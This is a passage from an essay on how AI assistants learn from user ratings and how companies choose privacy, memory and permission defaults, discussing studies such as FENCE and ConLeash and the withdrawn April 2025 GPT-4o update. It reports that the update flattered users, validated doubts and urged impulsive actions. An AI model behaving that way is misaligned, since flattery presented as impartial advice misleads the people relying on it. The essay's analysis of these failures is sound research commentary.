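It is also uncertain how much of this bias reaches the assistant. Sharma and colleagues wrote 360 prompts designed to tempt a model into disempowering answers, generated 32 answers to each, and used a preference model trained to reward helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness to select the best. The selected answers were about as disempowering as the answers in general, so the selection neither worsened the problem much nor reduced it. Companies also train assistants on examples generated from written principles, which may counteract the effect of ratings. Two of the paper's four authors worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude and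 had the data.

### The update that OpenAI withdrew

OpenAI's April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT, shows the risk of giving ratings more weight. The updated model, released on the 24th and 25th, flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them into impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on the 28th.

OpenAI said the update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company considered this signal useful because a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong. But its early assessment was that this and other changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI didn't say how much each change contributed. It had also seen memory make the sycophancy worse in some cases.

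The tests before the launch didn't catch the problem. OpenAI had no test for sycophancy, its other automatic tests looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like the new version. Some expert testers said the model "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' apparent approval.

The A/B test was a poor check on the training because it relied partly on the same kind of evidence. If people give flattering answers a thumbs-up, a model trained on those ratings will flatter them and get a thumbs-up in the test too. A company needs at least one measure that doesn't depend on whether users were pleased at the time.

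User feedback also helped expose the problem, since it was among the signals OpenAI monitored in the two days after the launch. So the episode shows only that a small test built on ratings and usage missed users' objections, not that users can't recognise sycophancy. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to let expert judgement block a launch even when the A/B tests look good. In a shorter statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and said it would give long-term satisfaction much more weight.

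### What people click and what they say they want

Social media companies have relied on user behaviour for much longer than AI companies have, and research on news feeds compares that behaviour with what people say they want. The gap between the two resembles the privacy paradox, in which people say they value privacy but still give up their data, except that people using news feeds give up their time.

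In *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026), young American adults had one minute to scroll through eight posts and react as they normally would. They then divided ten coins among eight other posts of the same types, according to what they wanted in an ideal feed. The 20 people in the final sample gave clearly more coins to reliable sources, but they didn't engage with reliable sources any more than with unreliable ones.

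In interviews, the same people arranged a feed for an imaginary person of about their own age. They put trustworthy sources near the top, and their feeds resembled an engagement-ranked feed less than randomly ordered feeds did. Their feeds also included about as wide a mix of political views as the engagement feed, which is some evidence against the worry that people who choose for themselves will shut out everyone they disagree with.

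The study can't show how common the gap is, because Kim and colleagues excluded people who didn't have one. They excluded only four of the 38 otherwise eligible people for this reason, but the test for a gap was easy to meet. A person had a gap if she engaged with a low-quality post and later gave that type of post at most one coin, which is close to an even share of ten coins across eight posts. The coins were also free, so people could use them to look responsible, and a feed for an imaginary person may reflect what people think others ought to read.

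A company can misread a click. One participant liked a single post about a conspiracy theory and then got a flood of similar ones. Someone can enjoy one such post, or click on it out of disbelief, without wanting a feed full of them.

### The case for trusting behaviour

A company could ask users what they want instead of relying on clicks and ratings, but what people say is unreliable too. Ghafouri and colleagues describe 1964 research by the political scientist Philip Converse, who found that people asked the same political questions months apart often gave almost unrelated answers. Many seemed to have no opinion and to make one up to be polite. Wording also matters, since people choose differently when told of a 90% survival rate than when told of 10% mortality.

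Ratings of AI answers show the same instability. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the least consistent raters from existing sets of ratings, the majority verdict on whether something was harmful changed for 18.6% of prompts. If a company replaced clicks with survey questions, its results could therefore depend a good deal on whose answers it counted. One test that Ghafouri and colleagues suggest for a genuine preference is whether it predicts what a person does, so even critics of ratings need behaviour to check what people say.

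For much of what assistants do, users' behaviour is also good evidence of what they want. A programmer who keeps using an assistant because its code runs has tested its answers before judging them. Software accounts for about 40% of the conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that people probably have stable preferences when one answer is clearly better than another.

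Overriding people's choices also raises the question of who decides what they really want. OpenAI's testers turned out to be right about GPT-4o, but a company that habitually discounts its users' reactions could just as easily dismiss a justified complaint. Kleinberg and colleagues simply assume that people's reflective preferences are the ones that count. But a man who means to watch lectures and instead watches comedy every evening may have misjudged what he enjoys. And an assistant that replaced Ana's values, even with better ones, would be disempowering her by Sharma and colleagues' definition.

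The wish to defer can also be authentic. Sharma and colleagues accept that the high ratings might reflect "a robust human desire to defer", and that deferring isn't a problem in itself. People writing in a second language may want a message they can send as it is. Ana may find quarrels exhausting and be glad to let the assistant handle her side of one. Treating these choices as mistakes would be condescending and would leave people with more work.

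I think this defence works when people know what they are getting, as when someone asks for comfort and enjoys it. It doesn't cover most of the flattery in Cheng and colleagues' experiments, because participants often described the flattering AI as "objective", "fair" or "honest". Someone who enjoys flattery because she takes it for an impartial opinion has shown that she wants impartial opinions, and the company that trains on her rating will give her fewer of them. Ana can defer to the assistant about her own affairs, but her satisfaction can't show whether its advice was fair to her sister.

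### Asking later, or asking differently

Suppose the assistant writes a furious letter to Ana's landlord for her. She gives it a thumbs-up and sends it, and two weeks later he tells her he won't renew her lease. A better signal than her thumbs-up would take some account of what happened after she sent the letter.

The simplest way to check whether a rating holds up is to request it again later. Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, built a browser extension that prompts people to rate a conversation when it ends and to reconsider the rating after a related event. For example, someone who asked a chatbot about holidays might get the second prompt when a booking confirmation arrives by email. Eight people used the extension for two weeks and gave second ratings for 71 of 182 conversations. When they changed their rating of how much they trusted the answer,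 they usually lowered it, often because they had since checked other sources.

With eight people rating several qualities each time, this could easily be chance. People who rate an answer later can also blame or credit it for something it didn't cause, as Ana would if her landlord had been planning to sell anyway. The extension has to track people's browsing and email to detect when to ask. It keeps the browsing history on the user's device until they agree to share it, which requires another request for consent.

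A quicker alternative, described in *RLHS* (2025), is to have people judge an answer after seeing a simulation of its consequences. Under the paper's assumptions, the further ahead they can see, the closer their choices come to those of someone who knew how everything turned out. Ordinary ratings are the case in which they see no consequences. Ana might have been less pleased with the letter if she had first read a few plausible replies from her landlord. But if the simulation were too optimistic, her rating would be too high.

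A company can also prompt people to think about what they want while they are using the product. Barua, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Compass*, tested this on YouTube Shorts, a feed of short videos. Their browser extension notices, for example, when someone has watched several clips about video games and then dislikes one, and offers to show fewer of them. Fifteen people used either this version or one that left it to them to state and update their preferences. Over ten days:

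| | With prompts | Without prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Changes to stated preferences, per person | 11.50 | 0.14 |
| Share of the feed that people wanted to see | 49.3% | 20.3% |
| Share of watching time spent on it | 58.7% | 21.0% |

The group without prompts made about one change in total, which fits the evidence that few people return to a settings page. Both groups found their version about equally easy to use. The prompted version also adjusted the feed automatically, by imitating the viewing habits of someone with the stated preferences, while the other group had to start this process by hand and rarely did. Barua and colleagues think the automatic adjustment explains much of the improvement. People may need both a prompt to say what they want and a system that acts on it without further reminders.

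Regret is a much less reliable measure of a bad choice when people don't realise that anything went wrong, though it seems the most natural measure and would probably catch Ana's letter. Most of the users whom Sharma and colleagues identified as having acted on false beliefs still held those beliefs at the end of the conversation. Others may regret what they did but never come back to tell the assistant.

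*Tailored to you* (2026) followed people over several sessions with a chatbot. Those who had a personalised version, based on either memory or a survey, didn't report clearly more regret about what they had shared or decided than those who didn't have one. Personalisation may have been harmless, or its effects may have been too hard to notice. Participants in every group also rated the chatbot as more competent as the sessions went on, so a company can't assume from rising ratings that its assistant has improved.

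All of these methods take more of people's attention than a thumbs-up does, but a training signal, unlike consent, doesn't have to come from everyone. A company could pay a few thousand randomly chosen users to rate answers again after a month and train a preference model on the results, without asking anything of other users. But people in a crisis would be the least likely to take part, and immediate ratings are especially likely to mislead in conversations like theirs.

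## Proposed defaults and the trials of them

A company can learn which answers are good by asking a few thousand users, but it still has to decide what happens to the chats, memories and money of users who haven't chosen. Researchers and companies have proposed several ways to decide. Which one suits a particular decision depends on how much users' preferences differ, whether anyone can undo a mistake, how much harm a mistake could do, and how much the company gains from a particular answer.

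### Keeping sensitive topics out of memory

In October 2026 a team from two American universities described a design called FENCE in *What should AI forget?* They first asked 146 people about times when they had told an AI something and later wanted it to forget. The 179 incidents fell into 15 categories. Privacy law already gives special protection to some of these, such as health and religious belief, but mostly not to others, such as loneliness, low self-esteem or a tense relationship with a colleague.

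FENCE shows new users the 15 categories, all ticked, and they can untick any they don't mind the assistant remembering. A classifier then checks each message for the ticked categories. If it detects one, FENCE keeps the whole conversation out of memory, though within that conversation the assistant can still use what the user said. A banner names the category and lets the user override the decision.

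This takes one page of reading and an occasional correction, so it suits someone like Ana, but it depends on how accurate the classifier is. The team tested several models on 1,300 messages that three researchers had labelled. The one built into FENCE found 82% of the labels that belonged, and about a third of the labels it applied were wrong. A larger model found 94% and was wrong about as often. These errors can add up over 15 categories. From the published figures, FENCE's model applied about 4.5% of the labels that didn't belong, so if its mistakes were independent and evenly spread, about half of all ordinary messages would trigger at least one category. The real figure is probably lower, because mistakes are more likely in messages that are already sensitive for another reason, where an extra label changes nothing.

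Fifteen people tried FENCE and an ordinary memory page, in varying order. Each used an invented disclosure based on something they had once wanted an AI to forget. With the ordinary version, only three found the memory page by themselves, while seven told the chatbot to forget. Twelve found FENCE's behaviour easier to understand, and ten trusted it more. FENCE may also have reduced mental effort, but that difference could be due to chance.

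The team concludes that people didn't find that the stronger protection reduced usefulness. The trial could hardly have detected such a loss, because each person rated FENCE after a single prepared request, and users only have to explain everything again weeks after the assistant forgets it. One participant foresaw a problem with chats that run for months, where a single sensitive passage would keep all the rest out of memory.

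FENCE also removes a protected conversation from the user's history after 24 hours unless she extends the period or relaxes the protection. If Ana asked about a symptom on Monday and came back on Wednesday to reread the answer, it would be gone. This default is risky for inattentive people because they can't undo the deletion. A milder FENCE setting, which keeps the chat in the history but out of memory, would be a better default.

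Anthropic introduced a similar default two months earlier. According to its announcement, *Claude's memory works everywhere, and you decide what's in it*, memory is on by default for personal accounts, but Claude doesn't save sensitive topics such as health, ethnicity, religion, politics and gender identity unless the user turns on a second setting. It never saves some information, including government ID numbers, criminal history and immigration status. Anthropic's public list omits several of FENCE's categories, such as emotional vulnerability, and the announcement has no figures for how often Claude saves something it shouldn't.

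The same update made Claude save memories during a chat instead of afterwards. The Next Web's *Anthropic merges Claude chat and Cowork memory, on by default* objects that this removes a pause in which a user might have decided the chat wasn't worth keeping. Deleting the chat later doesn't delete the memories that came from it, which the user has to delete separately.

Both designs let the company write the definitions and change them. Keeping something out of memory also doesn't stop the company from training on the conversation or letting staff read it. FENCE explicitly leaves those risks out of its scope. A user who sees a banner about protection may not realise how narrow the protection is.

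### A sealed mode for health

Sealed Mode is an attempt to cover those other uses. Christakis proposes that chatbots offer a clearly labelled place for conversations about health and wellbeing, with these defaults:

- The company doesn't train on the conversations, except for narrow safety purposes that it defines beforehand.
- It shows no advertising there and doesn't use the conversations to choose advertising elsewhere.
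- Any memory stays inside the sealed area, where the user can read and delete it.
- The company deletes conversations quickly.
- Staff read them only in exceptional cases that meet written criteria.
- Technical controls restrict and log access, and outsiders review it periodically.

A temporary chat already offers some of this, but nothing from it carries over to the next one. With Sealed Mode, someone managing diabetes could return each week without starting again. Christakis thinks the technology largely exists, and points to Apple's Private Cloud Compute, which processes requests on servers designed so that Apple can't see or keep the data. That example supports the claim that a company could build Sealed Mode, but it doesn't show whether people would use it. Christakis accepts that his recommendations still need testing.

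My main doubt is about the attention this requires, because Ana would have to choose the sealed area before she started typing, and sensitive conversations often begin as something else. She might begin with her letter to the landlord about damp and be describing her asthma by the fourth message. The assistant could offer to move the conversation, but it would need a classifier like FENCE's, and her first messages would already be outside the sealed area.

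A company could also use the label as marketing while defining the safety exceptions broadly, or use the sealed area as an excuse to be careless with everything else. Christakis therefore wants some independent check, but leaves open whether this should be a voluntary standard, a certificate or a seal from a data-protection authority. Stricter limits on human review could also let problems go unnoticed, since reviewers sometimes discover that an assistant is giving dangerous medical advice.

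### Predicting what a user would allow

An agent that books trips and fills in forms needs many pieces of personal information, and asking the user about each one would take up the attention the agent is meant to save. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, tested whether software could answer for the user. About 200 Americans imagined they were training a personal assistant and decided what it could share with various tools, such as a passport number with a travel site. They could answer "always" or "never", or say yes or no just once and be asked again next time.

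A language model then predicted each person's decisions from their other decisions, age, education and attitudes to privacy, and from the choices of people who had decided similarly. The comparison in the first row of the table was calculated from the published counts.

| Method | Share of requests it decides | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Say yes to everything | 100% | 69% |
| Prediction with no past decisions | 100% | 67% |
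| Prediction with decisions from 1 to 4 tasks | 100% | 78% |
| Prediction with all available decisions | 100% | 85% |
| The same, only when the model is confident | 26% | 94% |

For a new user, the predictions were slightly less accurate than always saying yes, though always saying yes would override every refusal. With all the available history, the model would wrongly grant about five requests in 100 and wrongly refuse about ten. Accuracy varied from person to person, and was 49% for one participant who shared freely in some areas of life and refused in others.

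These figures cover only the "always" and "never" answers. More than half the time, people had asked the assistant to check with them again, and Wu and colleagues left those answers out because they don't show a settled preference. A real assistant would first have to work out which requests people want to decide for themselves.

The model also learns people's mistakes. When participants wrongly believed that a task required some piece of information, they shared it 78% of the time. A model that imitates them will overshare too, without the pause in which a person might notice the mistake. Somebody also has to decide how confident the model must be before it acts alone. A company that earns money when data flows to its partners would have reason to set that threshold low, and few users would find out what it was.

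### Consent within limits

In *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) leave the decision to the user but limit how far each approval extends. Suppose a user lets an agent search a folder of sales documents and clicks "always allow". In many systems, this approves the search tool itself, so the agent can later search her entire computer without asking. Their program, ConLeash, instead records where the agent may read, where it may send information, how sensitive the information is, and whether the agent may only read or also change things. It prompts the user again only when an action exceeds those limits. Users can also write rules in their own words that no later approval can override, such as never sending a certain tax form to anyone.

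On 984 test sequences, ConLeash allowed 98.3% of the harmless actions and caught 99.4% of those that went too far. An AI model wrote the sequences, and the correct answers came from ConLeash's own definition of a limit, so this mainly shows that the program does what its designers intended. The designers also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. ConLeash flagged 278 of the 291 actions that exceeded an earlier consent, while Claude Code's auto mode stopped six. But auto mode looks for dangerous actions, and most of these probably weren't dangerous. Flagging 278 actions would have meant asking users five or six questions per session on average.

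Sixteen people then did some tasks with ConLeash and others with ordinary permission prompts. They chose a limited "always allow" in 46.3% of their decisions with ConLeash, and an unlimited one in 13.3% of their decisions with the ordinary prompts. About 42% of the agent's actions went ahead under consent they had already given, and 15 of the 16 preferred ConLeash. ConLeash looks more promising than the standing rules in Yan's experiment, where people mostly chose "ask" when setting rules in advance. With ConLeash, people set the rule while looking at an actual request, so they had some idea what they were agreeing to.

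Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" to get rid of prompts. I think ConLeash's greatest advantage is that it limits what a careless click can do, though it won't make such people read the prompts. The study mostly measured which permissions people chose and what they thought of the design, so it's less clear how many harmful actions they would stop when a new prompt appeared. Whoever builds the prompt also decides which limits to offer, and could put a very broad one at the top.

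### Asking when the question comes up

A company can wait to ask users about a setting until it first makes a difference. For example, according to Anthropic's *Use Claude's chat search and memory to build on previous context*, the first time Claude declines to save something because it is sensitive, it shows a notice that lets the user turn on memory for sensitive topics.

Ana can answer this far more easily than a question at sign-up because she can see that it's about her asthma. According to the theory of defaults, an active choice is better only when answering is easy enough for what is at stake, and waiting to ask makes answering easier. It also spares people a question that never applies to them, so if 20 users in 100 ever mention a medical condition, the other 80 need never see the question.

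Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Aligning Personalized Conversational Recommendation Agents with Users' Privacy Preferences*, propose an agent that would estimate how each user weighs privacy against usefulness in each situation, and ask only when it was unsure or the situation was new. They present this as a framework, without evidence yet that it works. Awkwardly, the agent would learn what a user considers private by studying their reactions, such as whether they reword a question to make it vaguer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that advanced versions could even use physiological signals.

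The closest thing to a trial is probably the privacy panel that ten students used inside an imitation of ChatGPT, where a warning with an easy action attached changed what most of them sent. But users are busy when a setting first matters, and a company that wants a "yes" can present the question as the last step before Ana gets her answer. Training never creates an obvious moment to ask, because nothing Ana can see changes when a company trains on her chats.

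### Consent that expires

Suppose Ana connects her email to an assistant while she is looking for a flat. She finds one in March, but the assistant can still read her mail in December. An expiry date would end the permission without her having to remember it. Similarly, Android can already withdraw permissions from apps that people haven't opened for months.

How much attention expiring permissions take depends on how they expire. If Ana has given 12 permissions and each comes up for renewal monthly, she will face 144 questions a year, and by the summer she'll be approving them without reading them. With yearly renewal, she would face 12. If permissions lapse when she stops using them, she faces none until she wants one back. Letting unused permissions lapse seems best for connected accounts, since the worst result is usually a short delay.

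Nobody seems to have tested expiring consent for assistants. ConLeash doesn't yet support limits such as "allow for today". The nearest feature in Claude applies to certain organisations with their own retention periods. Anthropic deletes their memory entries if nobody has updated them within that period. This saves attention, but it could also delete a fact that never changes, such as an allergy.

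Companies could abuse expiring consent by making refusals expire too. Someone who has to refuse every few months will eventually agree. A fair rule would let consent expire but keep a refusal in force until the user changes it. Even then, expired consent to training wouldn't affect models already trained.

### A duty of loyalty

All these designs require the user to select, notice or check something. A legal duty of loyalty would bind the company whatever the user clicked. Doctors and lawyers have such duties because their clients depend on them and can't easily judge their work. Christakis quotes the privacy researcher Jennifer King, who told the US Congress in 2025 that chatbots have no comparable responsibility to put users' wellbeing above their business model.

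The law professors Neil Richards and Woodrow Hartzog have proposed requiring companies that hold people's data to act in those people's best interests. This would bar an assistant from secretly favouring a hotel that pays commission, even if Ana had accepted terms that allowed it. The rule would require almost no attention from her, since a regulator or court would check compliance.

Lina Khan and David Pozen criticised an earlier version of the idea in 2019. They argued that the managers of a company like Facebook already owe loyalty to its shareholders, whose profits depend on collecting users' data and holding their attention, so the company can't also be loyal to its users. They also feared that a vague duty would replace stronger measures, such as restricting the business model.

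I think the first objection is weaker than it looks, because companies must obey many laws that reduce their profits. It does show that the duty would be hardest to enforce in services funded by advertising, where it matters most. The second objection is more serious. "Best interests" is clear enough when a company takes money to mislead people, but much less clear when it decides how long to keep a chat or how brief an answer should be. A company could even cite its duty as a reason to overrule users. The case for the duty rests mainly on the comparison with professionals, and small experiments like those on FENCE and ConLeash couldn't test it.

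### What the companies' own rules require

AI companies have published rules for their models, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, that resemble parts of a duty of loyalty. According to OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec*, its models should follow a chain of command made up of the Spec and instructions from OpenAI, developers and users. OpenAI doesn't want them to pursue the benefit of humanity as a goal of their own, partly, it says, out of respect for human autonomy and intellectual freedom. Versions of the Spec from 2025 also forbid models to manipulate users or hide relevant facts to advance an agenda, or to treat OpenAI's revenue as a goal. But users come last in the chain of command, so models respect their autonomy only within limits that OpenAI and developers set.

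Anthropic's January 2026 constitution tells Claude to respect people's right to make decisions about their own lives, and not to influence them by exploiting psychological weaknesses or bypassing their reason. It allows Claude to be engaging only in the way a trusted friend is, by adding something to people's lives that makes them want to return. It also accepts that users may rely on Claude, provided they would endorse this on reflection. This is close to promising to serve users' reflective preferences, though Anthropic can't observe those any better than anyone else can.

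A published rule isn't evidence of how a model behaves. OpenAI's Model Spec included a rule against sycophancy in February 2025, but in April the company released an update to GPT-4o that it had to withdraw for flattering people. Outsiders can still use such rules to test a model and say precisely what has gone wrong. The rules mostly concern what a model does in conversation, while the company decides separately whether training on user data or personalised advertising is on by default.

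### Three cases

The table applies the four criteria to three decisions that Ana might leave to her assistant.

| | Training on her chats | Remembering a diagnosis | Buying a non-refundable ticket |
|---|---|---|---|
| How far users differ | Moderately, and many have no settled view | Greatly, even between two diagnoses of the same person | Little about wanting the right ticket, a lot about price and times |
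| Whether anyone can undo a mistake | Not in models already trained | Partly, if she finds the entry | Seldom |
| Possible harm | Usually small, occasionally serious | From embarrassment to losing a job, but forgetting can also be dangerous | The price of the ticket, or a missed event |
| What the company gains from "yes" | A lot | Something, since memory makes people stay | Depends on whether it earns commission |

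The second and fourth rows point towards leaving training off until the user agrees. Asking everyone to decide would be fairer than turning it on by default, but few users can judge the question. Most of the other proposals would have little effect on training. Memory categories don't affect it, and an agent's permissions apply only to its actions. Sealed Mode would remove some of the most sensitive chats, and a duty of loyalty could limit how long the company kept the rest, even for people who had agreed. A reasonable package would start with training off, invite people to opt in once they know the product, and let their consent lapse after a year. The argument that everyone gains from better models still favours an opt-out, but less strongly when the company itself sets the default.

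Choosing a default for medical diagnoses is harder, because either saving or not saving one can harm the user. If the assistant saves Ana's depression diagnosis, someone who shares her computer might see it. If it doesn't save the fact that she has coeliac disease, it might suggest a recipe that makes her ill. Not saving is still the better default, provided the assistant tells her that it hasn't saved the information. She can then add it in a few seconds, but if someone else reads a saved diagnosis, she can't undo that.

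Claude's notice does roughly this, but its setting is too broad. If Ana wants Claude to remember her coeliac disease, she must turn on a setting that also covers her religion, her politics and her depression, although Claude shows a notice each time it saves something of this kind. FENCE would let her separate health from religion, but would still treat both her diagnoses alike. I would rather the assistant asked about each item: "Shall I remember that you can't eat gluten?" This would take more questions, but they are easy to answer, and few people have many diagnoses.

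The assistant should ask Ana to approve the ticket purchase before it buys. She can check the request quickly, and a mistake may cost her hundreds of euros. Checking three such purchases a month, at thirty seconds each, would take her 18 minutes a year. The prompt should show the price, the date and the seller, and make clear that the ticket is non-refundable.

Predicting Ana's answer would be a poor substitute for asking her. Wu and colleagues' model predicted people's answers to requests to share payment details with 59% accuracy, among its worst results, and it would have refused most of the requests that people allowed. A limited consent suits repeated small purchases much better. Ana could allow train tickets of up to €30 from one company until the end of the month, and the assistant would ask about anything else. But she still wouldn't know about the tickets that the assistant didn't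 show her. If the company earns commission, she needs the duty of loyalty as well as the prompt.

### Paternalism and lost usefulness

The assistant has to do something when Ana hasn't chosen, so a company decides for her whether it turns a setting on or picks a more protective default. The objection that protection is paternalistic has more force against rules she can't change. For example, Claude won't save her immigration status even if she asks, so someone who uses it every week for help with a visa has to explain her situation every time. The risk to her if another person got into the account could be severe, which may justify the rule, but the rule overrides what could be an informed choice.

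A second objection is that protecting users makes assistants less useful. ITIF's *How Personalization Drives Consumer Choice and Autonomy* (2026), a report from an American technology-policy think tank, argues that autonomy requires more than freedom from influence. People with little attention to spare also need tools that help them act on their choices. An assistant that remembers a user's diet, disability or way of working saves her effort every day, and she may be freer with it than with one that remembers nothing and has a long list of settings. I think this is right, and a good reason not to switch off memory altogether.

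ITIF also notes that people keep using personalised services, and even pay for them, despite the worries they express in surveys. It describes a recurring "privacy panic" in which critics predict the worst and the public later finds the technology convenient, as happened with the radio tags now used in toll passes and hotel keycards. But using a service doesn't show that people want every practice that comes with it. ITIF reports that more than 80% of what people watched on Netflix in 2016 came from recommendations, which could mean that the recommendations were good or that people watch whatever they are shown.

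ITIF's warning about strict rules is harder to dismiss. Legal uncertainty has led companies to release some AI features in Europe late or in a reduced form, and complicated rules burden small firms more than large ones. ITIF proposes that governments treat low-risk conveniences differently from manipulation and act against demonstrable harms. That fits the four criteria fairly well. An assistant doesn't need a sealed mode to remember that a user prefers metric units, for example.

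The problem with waiting for demonstrable harm is that users notice the effort personalisation saves them more readily than anything it leaves out. ITIF also wants users to be able to move their profiles between services. This would give companies more reason to treat people well, since anyone who objected to a new default could leave without having to explain herself again. But moving her profile would also copy her most sensitive memories to another company, which is one more reason to decide carefully what goes into it.
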